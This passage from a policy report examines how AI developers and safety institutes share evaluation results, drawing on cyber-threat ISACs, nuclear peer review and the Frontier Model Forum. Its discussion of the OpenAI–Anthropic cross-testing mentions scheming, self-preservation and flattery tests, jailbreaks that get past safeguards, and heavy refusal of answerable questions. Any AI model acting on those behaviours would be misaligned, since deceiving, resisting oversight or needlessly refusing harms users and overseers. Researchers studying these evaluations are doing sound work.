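Evaluators can avoid most of these measures by sharing everything except the questions. UK AISI offers Inspect, a software toolkit for running evaluations, and announced in June 2026 that it was releasing more of the software behind its tests. Another institute can use the same tools with questions its own experts wrote. A leak at one institute then doesn't compromise the other's test, and a faulty question misleads only one of them.

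This independence costs more because each institute has to write its own questions. Five institutes with 500 questions each would spend $2.5 million at the invented price above, compared with $500,000 for one shared test. They also can't compare scores directly, since 60% on one test may be harder to reach than 70% on another. Institutes could roughly estimate how the scores on two tests relate by running both on several public models. For a finding that could delay a major release, a second test with different questions is probably worth the money.

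### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, built a classifier together as a safeguard. The classifier is an AI system that sorts conversations, and it was meant to separate dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Neither organization could show the other everything it knew, because the NNSA had classified information about weapons and Anthropic had private conversations between users and its Claude models.

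NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used the agency's example prompts to generate hundreds of artificial ones to test it. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. The agency never had to hand over its classified knowledge, and no user's conversation left the company.

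Anthropic reported that in the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The wrong labels, 3.8% of the total, were therefore all dangerous prompts that it missed. Since it missed 5.2% of the dangerous prompts, about 73% of all the prompts must have been dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If all of them were in this test, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless conversations could still have labeled all 80 correctly.

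That matters because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. When Anthropic used the classifier on real traffic, it raised some false alarms, for instance in conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together recognised these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

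According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used the artificial prompts for both training and testing, so the test may have missed the same kinds of questions as the classifier. A stricter check would use prompts that the NNSA wrote separately and withheld until the classifier was finished. Even so, the project is a good precedent for creating something to share, in this case a list of warning signs, when the underlying material has to stay secret.

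### Checking questions that nobody can see

The main objection to all these designs is that outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't read. Wohnig and colleagues complain that a private test gives its owner sole control of the questions, the scoring and who may take part, so nobody else can tell whether a better score reflects a better model.

FrontierMath shows how serious the problem can be. Epoch AI reported finding errors in about 1 in 20 problems when it reviewed a random sample a second time. After a later audit found many more, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released in June 2026, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. Models kept roughly the same ranking on the corrected version, but all scored higher.

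In a test of dangerous capabilities, such errors would make models look safer than they are. If 10 of the 48 questions in the invented biology test had wrong answer keys, a model that should score 74% would score about 59%, just below the developer's threshold of 60%. Ranking the models would not reveal the errors if every score fell by a similar amount.

However, publishing the questions does not guarantee against this. SWE-bench Verified had been public for a year and a half before OpenAI published the audit that found so many faulty problems. Experts had to check both tests question by question, and the FrontierMath audit did this while keeping nearly all the problems private. Private tests should therefore have a regular budget for full audits by people who did not write the questions. A second review of a small sample is cheaper, but FrontierMath's gave a badly misleading estimate.

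Releasing the questions after a test lets everyone else check the work too. For its second round, First Proof collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The authors tried them on several models under terms that required companies to delete the data, and the organisers then tested four AI systems on them. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems. Less than two weeks after testing began, the organisers published the problems, the solutions and the systems' logs. Mathematicians can now dispute any of the grades. However, the project needs new problems for every round, and ten are too few to detect small differences between systems.

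Cruz and Aji would add a public hash of the sealed questions before the test, so that organisers could not quietly change them afterwards. The hash can't show that the questions were good, but it makes the later release more convincing. Neither the hash nor the later release helps much if the questions would still be dangerous to publish years later. The evaluator could then release the harmless questions and let vetted outside experts read the rest, as long as the experts could publish the error rate they found.

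Independent replication catches other mistakes. Epoch AI's run of o3 showed that a developer's reported score could depend heavily on how it had run the test, even though both runs used FrontierMath problems. But a second evaluator that uses the same faulty questions will repeat their errors, which is another reason for at least two institutes to write separate tests of the most dangerous capabilities.

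## What threat intelligence and nuclear peer review show about sharing clubs

Technical safeguards can keep a test's questions from leaking, but they give a developer no reason to tell its competitors what the test found. Other industries have faced this problem for decades. Banks and other companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), and US nuclear operators review one another's plants and share the ratings in confidence.

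### From a member's report to an alert

An ISAC is a membership body through which firms in one industry exchange threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit. In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries to form ISACs, and the financial sector set up FS-ISAC a year later. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2013) puts its membership at over 7,000 in June 2010.

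Suppose a bank discovers that an email attachment has installed password-stealing software on an employee's computer. Its security staff record the sender's address, the website the software contacts and a hash of the file, which are known as indicators of compromise. The bank removes any customer details and sends the indicators to the ISAC, which can leave out the bank's name when it passes them on. The ISAC's analysts check whether other members have seen the same attack, add what they know about the attacker and write an alert explaining how to block the attack. Each member can then load the indicators into its security systems and search old records for signs of it. If a member finds any, it reports back and the analysts update the alert.

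Banks value anonymity because customers may leave after a breach. Anonymity works well among thousands of members, but in a club of six AI developers, a detailed report of an unusual test result would often reveal whose model it was.

Alerts carry a label showing how widely recipients may share the information. Most ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams.

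| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly, such as those on a call |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The wider security community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

The source chooses the label, and recipients need its permission to share more widely. Details of the same incident can have different labels. The bank might mark the website's address green so that every security team can block it, but mark its own identity red. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biology evaluations also divide a result into parts, but they set the audience for most parts in advance, while the protocol leaves each choice to the source. The labels rely on trust, since a recipient who ignores one breaks a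 club rule but not necessarily a law.

### Why members hold back

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that could share what they learned from their spending on security. Firm 1 spends x₁ and would lose L₁ in a breach. Firm 2 spends x₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of the resulting information. The probability of a breach at firm 1, P₁, falls with its own spending and with what it receives from firm 2. Firm 1 chooses its spending to minimise its total expected cost:

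P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

It therefore keeps spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by just one dollar.

In the simplest version of the model, receiving a dollar's worth of information is as good as spending a dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two firms would spend $100 if they shared nothing. If both share half of what they learn, each can spend about $67 and be as secure as before, because it receives the equivalent of another $33 from the other firm.

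Suppose firm 1 stops sharing but firm 2 does not. Firm 2 receives nothing, so it goes back to spending 100. It still shares half, which is worth 50 to firm 1, so firm 1 spends only 50. The table shows what each firm pays in every case. It includes an invented cost of 5 for preparing information to share, which the original model leaves out.

| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
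| **Firm 1 shares half** | Firm 1 pays 72, firm 2 pays 72 | Firm 1 pays 105, firm 2 pays 50 |
| **Firm 1 shares nothing** | Firm 1 pays 50, firm 2 pays 105 | Firm 1 pays 100, firm 2 pays 100 |

Each firm pays less if it shares nothing, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and pay 100 each, although they could have paid 72. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms can choose how much to share, no sharing is the only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither firm could do better by changing its own choice. Their proof needs something like the added cost of 5. Without it, a firm whose partner shares nothing pays 100 whether or not it shares, so it has no reason to prefer withholding.

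The firms withhold information even though the model leaves out competition. Neither gains when the other suffers a breach, and each withholds only so that its partner will do more work that both can use. An AI developer could reason the same way. If it gives a competitor its virology results, the competitor may run fewer virology tests and have less to offer in return.

Real clubs last for years, which makes cooperation easier. If firm 1 withholds its results and firm 2 responds by withholding from then on, firm 1 saves 22 in the first year and loses 28 in every later year. But firm 2 can only respond if it notices that firm 1 is withholding. A bank may eventually find out that another bank kept quiet about an attack, because the same attacker often hits both. An AI developer can keep a bad test result to itself without leaving similar evidence for others to find.

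Even under an enforceable agreement to share, each firm would spend too little on security, because it would ignore the benefit of its spending to the other firm. Sharing can also make a firm less secure. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because its savings exceed the increase in its expected losses. However, this calculation covers only the firms in the club. If an AI developer cut back its testing for the same reason, much of the added risk would fall on the public.

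Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy. Each firm would then care about the other's losses as much as its own. The subsidy equals the losses the club would expect under the best possible arrangement, so the payments balance on average if everyone behaves well. The club would need to know how likely a breach was at each firm and how much it would cost, which would be hard even for banks.

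### An insurance rule for the financial sector

Liu and colleagues looked for a more practical rule for FS-ISAC. In their model, a firm that reports a breach also loses some of its reputation, though less if a competitor reports one too. They examined three ways of charging for membership and found that each could fail.

If membership is free, either nobody shares or one firm supplies all the information and the other relies on it. The firm that shares is the one with the most assets to protect relative to what it would lose by disclosing. If fees rise with a firm's assets, even that firm may hold back, because its higher fee also entitles it to more of what others report. If members pay for the amount of information they request, the model predicts that nobody shares, at least when the top fee rises in proportion to the information available. None of these fees depends on what a member contributes.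 An ISAC would struggle to set a fee that did, because it can't see what its members know but don't report.

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the fee with insurance. Every member would pay a premium equal to the members' average expected loss from breaches, and the pool would compensate members that suffered one. If the pool could not cover all the losses, each victim would get a share in proportion to its loss. Large firms would also pay a supplement to compensate small ones, for which the average premium would be too expensive.

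Members would then have a reason to share, because a useful report lowers everyone's premium. In a club of 100, a report that prevents $1 million of expected losses elsewhere lowers the sender's own premium by $10,000. But spreading losses across members also weakens each member's incentive to prevent its own. If a member spends $1 on security and prevents $50 of its own expected insured losses, its premium falls by only 50 cents. Liu and colleagues note that the effective cost of investing in security rises in proportion to the number of members, but they do not treat this as a serious problem. The club would probably also need minimum security standards.

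Support for this rule comes from the model and a simulation of 100 firms, not from a trial. The rule would be harder to apply to AI, where insurers have little loss history and the worst harms would fall on people outside the club. A policy covering only members' own losses would ignore those harms, so a developer's premium would have to reflect its liability to others.

### Who contributes and how useful the data are

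Early evidence fitted the pessimistic models. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

More recent figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free US government service that passes indicators between computers in real time. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the service had 304 participants in 2020 and 105 in 2024. A few participants supplied most of the indicators. The total fell from 9.9 million in 2021 to 0.8 million in 2022, after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million stopped taking part. It recovered to 10.3 million in 2024, mainly because of one private company, which supplied 89% of the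 collection open to all participants.

Liu and colleagues predict a similar pattern for a club with free membership, with one member doing nearly all the sharing. The company is a cybersecurity platform that passes on data from its clients, so it can contribute millions of indicators without admitting to a breach of its own. A sharing club for AI might likewise get most of its material from outside evaluators, who have less to lose from an embarrassing result than developers do.

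Official reviews of US sharing are more positive. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), written by the inspectors general of several agencies, concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), from Congress's audit office, found that policies under the 2015 Act had helped. Homeland Security auditors asked 135 participants about the automated service, and the ten that answered found it useful. One contributor accounts for most of the rise in volume, so the rise is weak evidence of better protection.

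Companies can also buy threat intelligence, and the top suppliers charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors. Licences normally stop customers from showing the data to outsiders, but one of the researchers got access as an intern at a company that subscribed to both vendors. The data covered 2013 to 2018 and included 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators.

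Both vendors tracked 22 of the same attacker groups. Even for these groups, only 2.5% to 4.0% of indicators on average appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When an indicator appeared in both, one vendor listed it about a month after the other. The researchers treated an indicator as valid for 360 days, whereas earlier work had used 30, so they were more likely to overestimate the overlap than to underestimate it. They also found almost no overlap between the vendors' feeds and four free feeds.

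If the two vendors had searched independently and produced lists of similar size, such a small overlap would mean that each had found well under a tenth of what there was to find. They probably found more than that, because vendors watch different clients' networks and so tend to see different attacks. Either way, the small overlap is a good argument for pooling, because it means that most of what a second feed contains is new, though it doesn't show that the new material is useful. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) draws almost the opposite conclusion, that the small overlap suggests paid feeds add little coverage.

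Usefulness is harder to establish. *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) measured a wide range of public and commercial feeds and found significant limitations in using them for their stated purposes. Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. These customers cared more about saving their analysts' time than about missed threats, and preferred small, carefully selected feeds. An AI company with a few biosecurity specialists might similarly prefer a short analysis of a competitor's findings to thousands of pages of transcripts.

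Evaluation results would probably overlap more than these feeds do, because developers test similar models for many of the same abilities. Members would therefore learn fewer new facts from each other, but they could use the overlap to check whether a finding holds for more than one model.

### Legal protection under the 2015 Act

Firms may also keep quiet because they fear legal trouble. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyberthreats with each other and with the federal government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies that follow the Act's rules are protected from lawsuits over the sharing, and antitrust law does not treat it as illegal cooperation between competitors. The information is also exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements. In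 return, companies must remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

The Act leaves sharing voluntary, so it removes a penalty without adding a reward. In the payoff table, it would reduce the cost of 5, but even if that cost fell to zero, a firm whose partner shares would pay 67 if it shared too and 50 if it did not.

The Act has recently depended on short-term renewals. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* dates the next renewal to 3 February, a few days after that deadline. The renewal lasted until 30 September. A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026), so it was still in force in early December 2026.

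A longer renewal has wide support but has stalled in the Senate. In *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Starks (2026) reported that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

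The lapses are a rough test of how much the protections matter. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange intelligence. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. This is one person's impression, and firms may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the protections. Still, it suggests that established relationships can survive a lapse and that a new club would have more trouble. The alliance also addresses free riding by requiring every member to contribute.

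The Act does not specifically address AI. Its definition of a threat indicator includes methods of defeating security controls, which might cover a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. A high score on a virology test seems much less likely to fit the definition. Daniel thought the current wording could cover much of what AI companies need, but wanted Congress to add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the output of another company's model without permission.

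### Peer review of nuclear plants

A much closer precedent for sharing evaluation results is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because its members share judgements about their own safety. US nuclear operators founded it in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made a similar mistake with a similar valve in 1977. Their reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

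INPO collects reports of such incidents and sends the lessons to every member. It also evaluates each plant about every two years. A team that includes staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks on site watching operators work, inspecting equipment and interviewing managers. It then reports its findings to the company's chief executive and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO shares the ratings with other chief executives but not with the public. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how INPO's president would show the results, company by company, to all the chief executives at an annual meeting.

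The ratings are therefore a club good. INPO avoids the main problem in the models of ISACs because a visiting team looks for a company's weaknesses, so the company does not decide which ones to report.

Members have strong reasons to take part and to act on what the team finds. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down, and its staff can read INPO's evaluation reports at the plants. A company also depends on its competitors' safety, because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the regulator against every reactor in the country. The title of Rees's book refers to this shared fate.

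Confidential reviews and peer pressure sometimes failed to change a badly run plant's management until the regulator acted publicly. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent a harsh letter about the company's leadership, and its president and chairman left within months.

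Confidentiality means that outsiders have to trust the club to be strict with its members. When a public-interest group sued to obtain INPO's reports on plant incidents, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could keep them secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. The ruling protected the flow of information to the regulator, but it also kept the public from checking what INPO or the regulator did with that information.

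US plants became more reliable. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. INPO probably contributed, but the regulator tightened its rules and operators gained experience over the same period, so the trend can't show how much. The reviews also missed at least one major problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the damage, which had developed over several years.

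### How far the comparisons apply

An attack indicator, a plant rating and an AI evaluation result have quite different consequences for the member that shares them.

| | Attack indicator | Plant rating | AI evaluation result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | An outside attacker | The member's own plant | The member's own model |
| How long it matters | Often days or months | Until the next review | A score, until the next model; a dangerous procedure, for years |
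| What a competitor learns | Little of commercial value | Little of commercial value | How good an unreleased model is and perhaps how to improve its own |
| Main harm from a leak | Attackers change their methods | Embarrassment and political pressure | Commercial loss and, for some layers, help for attackers |

Banks compete for customers, but they all want to stop the same thieves. A bank can share a thief's web address without revealing much about itself, and the address is often useless within weeks. Some AI information is similar. If criminals use a particular prompt to get past several companies' safeguards, each company wants to block it, and the prompt loses most of its value once they do. An ISAC's methods suit that kind of information well, but they suit a developer's own test results less well because an unfavourable result describes a fault in the developer's product rather than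 an attacker's behaviour.

A leak also does less harm when the information is short-lived. Paid vendors vet their customers because attackers who see their own addresses in a feed will know that someone has detected them. The attackers then move to new addresses, which defenders have to find. But if a transcript with working laboratory instructions leaks, the instructions remain usable. Labels that are adequate for web addresses may therefore be too weak for transcripts, since a single careless recipient can do permanent damage.

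INPO handles embarrassing information about its own members, but its founders rarely competed with each other. In 1979 most US electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so a company in Ohio lost no customers when one in Georgia learned how it trained its operators. AI developers, however, sell similar products to the same customers. No US regulator can shut down their models as the nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor, and no insurer provides cover they can't do without. An AI club could copy INPO's confidentiality more easily than these outside pressures.

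The offshore oil industry has tried to adapt the model. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies set up a safety institute like INPO. It recognised that they competed more directly than nuclear operators and guarded their technology more closely. It also wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, because lobbying would compromise its judgement on safety. The industry instead created the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute in 2011.

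## How AI companies share results with one another

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to an ISAC. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund it, but its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a subcommittee of Congress that it has a policy against lobbying (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). That policy sets it apart from the American Petroleum Institute.

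In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. In May 2026 the Forum still had the same six members, and only they could take part.

### What members may share and how they may use it

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. The last column of the table shows how each category applies to the hypothetical biology test from the first section.

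| Category | The Forum's examples | In the invented biology test |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, harmful material planted in training data | The wording that gets past the planned safeguards |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, signs of a cyberattack | Nothing, unless someone tries to steal or tamper with the model |
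| Capabilities of concern | Abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or autonomous action | The score of 74%, and the finding that the developer cannot rule out expert-level help |

Alignment results fit the Forum's categories less easily. A model that lies to its users arguably has a weakness that compromises safety, but the Forum's examples in that category are all things an attacker might do. The third category covers what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to share alignment problems more readily than dangerous capabilities. Under the Forum's categories, however, developers have clearer permission to warn competitors about a model that is good at virology than about one that hides its mistakes.

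The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the scope of sharing narrow. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that well-defined categories bring together the teams that work on each risk and spare them reports they can't use. The brief lists nine permitted uses of shared information: detecting threats, evaluating models, improving safeguards, monitoring for misuse, finding weaknesses in a member's own systems, planning for incidents, doing safety research, writing safety policies and developing models more safely. For example, a member may generate artificial training data to close a known safety gap. The list does not include uses that only make a product more capable.

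These limits help protect intellectual property, because a company can explain how its model fails without inviting competitors to build on the explanation. They presumably also help members show an antitrust authority why they are talking to each other. The Forum describes its other legal and technical protections only in general terms and mentions no penalty in its public documents for a member that breaks the rules.

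### How a finding might reach another member

The Forum has not published a step-by-step procedure, so this hypothetical example is based on its rules. Developer A finds that its unreleased model scores 74% on the biology test when it has a literature search tool and does not refuse to answer. A's biosecurity staff and lawyers agree that this is a capability of concern. Sharing under the Forum's agreement is voluntary, so A could keep the result to itself, but it decides to share it.

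Company A then has to choose which layers to send. It withholds the 48 questions and writes a short report with the score, the test conditions and a general description of the elicitation method. Deciding whether to share the wording that defeats its safeguards is harder. Under the Forum's tiers for biology evaluations, such a flaw would normally stay private until A has fixed it, but the agreement lists jailbreaks among the things members may share. If the same wording also works on other companies' models, A has a good reason to send it immediately, because those companies need it to fix their own models.

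The report reaches the safety team at developer B. B had run a similar test with plain prompting, on which its model scored 55%, and concluded that the model lacked the capability. B now repeats the test with a search tool and without refusals, and the model scores 71%. B adds filters for virology questions before releasing the model. The agreement permits both uses of the report, and B didn't need A's questions.

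But suppose B's product staff hear about the search tool and build one into an assistant for scientists. This would break the limits on use, but A would struggle to prove it, because a search tool is an obvious idea. B has also learned roughly how capable A's next model is. Sending the report only to named safety staff would reduce both problems, but this is hard in a company where the same researchers work on safety and capabilities. A could avoid much of the commercial loss by waiting to share the report until its model is on sale, when B can test it anyway, but by then B may have released its own model without the filters.

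### What the Forum has reported

Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had arranged briefings for researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

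Outsiders can check almost none of this. The Forum has published no count of reports, no example of one and no measure of what changed as a result. Its statements are consistent with all six companies sharing hundreds of findings, but also with two companies supplying nearly everything. They do not show whether any member has warned the others about a dangerous capability before releasing the model. The update states that members shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, but none of its concrete examples is clearly a capability result.

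The Forum could publish more without giving away secrets. It could follow the auditors of the government's automated cyberthreat service and publish yearly totals and the number of contributing members, along with the typical time to fix a flaw. Because the Forum has only six members, monthly figures might lead people to guess which company had found something, but yearly figures would reveal little.

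The February update also announced a pilot in which the Frontier Model Forum would share information with developers outside its membership. The Forum planned further channels with governments and others, and wanted to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish. In September 2026 the update was still the newest item in the Forum's news list, so outsiders could not tell from the list whether the pilot had begun.

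### Voluntary sharing and incident reports

The Forum distinguishes sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and information can flow in any direction among companies, researchers and governments. An incident report is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually required by a law or an agreement. Developer A's test result is not an incident in this sense because nobody has used the model to do harm, so B may have no way to learn of it before release except through a voluntary channel. The Forum thinks minor anomalies and near misses also belong in voluntary channels, because serious cases would be hard to spot if a law required reports of everything.

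The Frontier Model Forum keeps information sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting. In its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum states that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It also warns lawmakers that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if joining a sharing group exposes them to reporting duties.

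How much a legal duty to report incidents discourages sharing depends on what triggers the duty. If the law requires a developer to report a serious event whether or not it has told its competitors, sharing adds no new duty, though it may make a failure to report easier to discover. The deterrent is probably stronger for the recipient. Company B might read a report from company A, search its own records and discover that attackers had already exploited the same flaw in its model. B would then have to report an incident it might otherwise never have noticed, which gives it a reason not to look too closely. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving companies extra time, or protection from penalties, when they discover an incident this way.

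The Forum's brief cites no case in which a reporting law reduced sharing. Broad reporting duties would also burden the Forum's members, so they have a self-interested reason to give this warning, as well as experience of the problem.

### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested the Claude models through the public API, which is open to any customer. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

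| OpenAI's tests | What they measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model obeys its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores at protecting a password |
| Jailbreaking | Whether prompts can get past a model's training to refuse | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Whether a model invents facts when it cannot look them up | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and hallucinated more |
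| Scheming | Whether a model deceives or pursues hidden aims in invented scenarios | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Readers need other numbers to interpret the 70% figure. Suppose two models are each wrong on half the questions they attempt. Out of 100 questions, a model that refuses 70 makes 15 errors, while one that refuses 10 makes 45. The first model misleads users less often but is also much less helpful. OpenAI found that the Claude models' accuracy was still low on the questions they answered.

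Anthropic's tests covered flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for human misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resistant to jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that its models needed to improve on flattery and cooperation with misuse, and said these findings largely matched its own priorities. It also valued some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios because they went beyond its usual tests.

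The scores are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. In one test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI's staff found difficult prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, then gave the same prompts to Claude. This favours Claude, whose weak points may lie elsewhere. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude matched o3 after OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI also warned that the tests were deliberately difficult and did not show how often the models misbehave in real use. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out in late August.

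Both companies published their findings, so everyone benefited, not just the members of a club. But the models were already on sale, so competitors could study them anyway, and the exchange revealed little about future products. It is therefore weak evidence that two competitors would show each other the results that matter most to a developer like B, those for a dangerous, unreleased model.

### A second agreement that fell through

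The two companies later came close to repeating the exercise, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news service, gave the terms in *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Earlier in 2026, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and dangers in each other's models. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models but not unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data, which would have given the test questions some protection.

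The companies abandoned the deal for reasons that are not public. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, suggests that trade secrets, copying and legal liability would all have worried the lawyers. Trade secrets seem the weakest explanation, since the tests would have covered only models that any customer can query. Copying is a slightly better explanation, because a tester can train its own model on the answers it collects, although a customer can do the same.

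The concern about liability is more convincing. If a competitor warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous, and the company releases it anyway, anyone the model harms can use the warning in court. The company's own tests create a similar record, but the company has more control over what that record contains. Ehsan argues that the first company to accept outside testing takes on this risk while the others avoid it, so only a rule that applies to every company would work. That may be too pessimistic, since both companies accepted outside testing in 2025. A voluntary scheme could also treat a warning that leads to a quick fix as evidence of care, although a court would not have to agree.

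No second exchange seems to have followed, but the idea has powerful supporters. In July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Elon Musk wanted competitors to review one another's models before release. He suggested that, as an immediate step, the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security.

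### Sharing information about copied models

In 2026 the Forum's members began using their channel to counter distillation, the unauthorised copying of models through their output. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

Pooling results helps because each company sees only part of what a copier does. In a hypothetical example, three companies each investigate any group of accounts that sends 20,000 suspicious requests in a week. A copier that sends 15,000 to each company would escape notice despite sending 45,000 in total. The companies could find it by comparing account details, networks and prompt hashes, without showing one another any customer's conversation.

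The cooperation is more limited than the news reports suggested. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Meserole's testimony that, because of antitrust law, members had to be "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. They may therefore be able to compare signs of distillation but not agree on how to respond.

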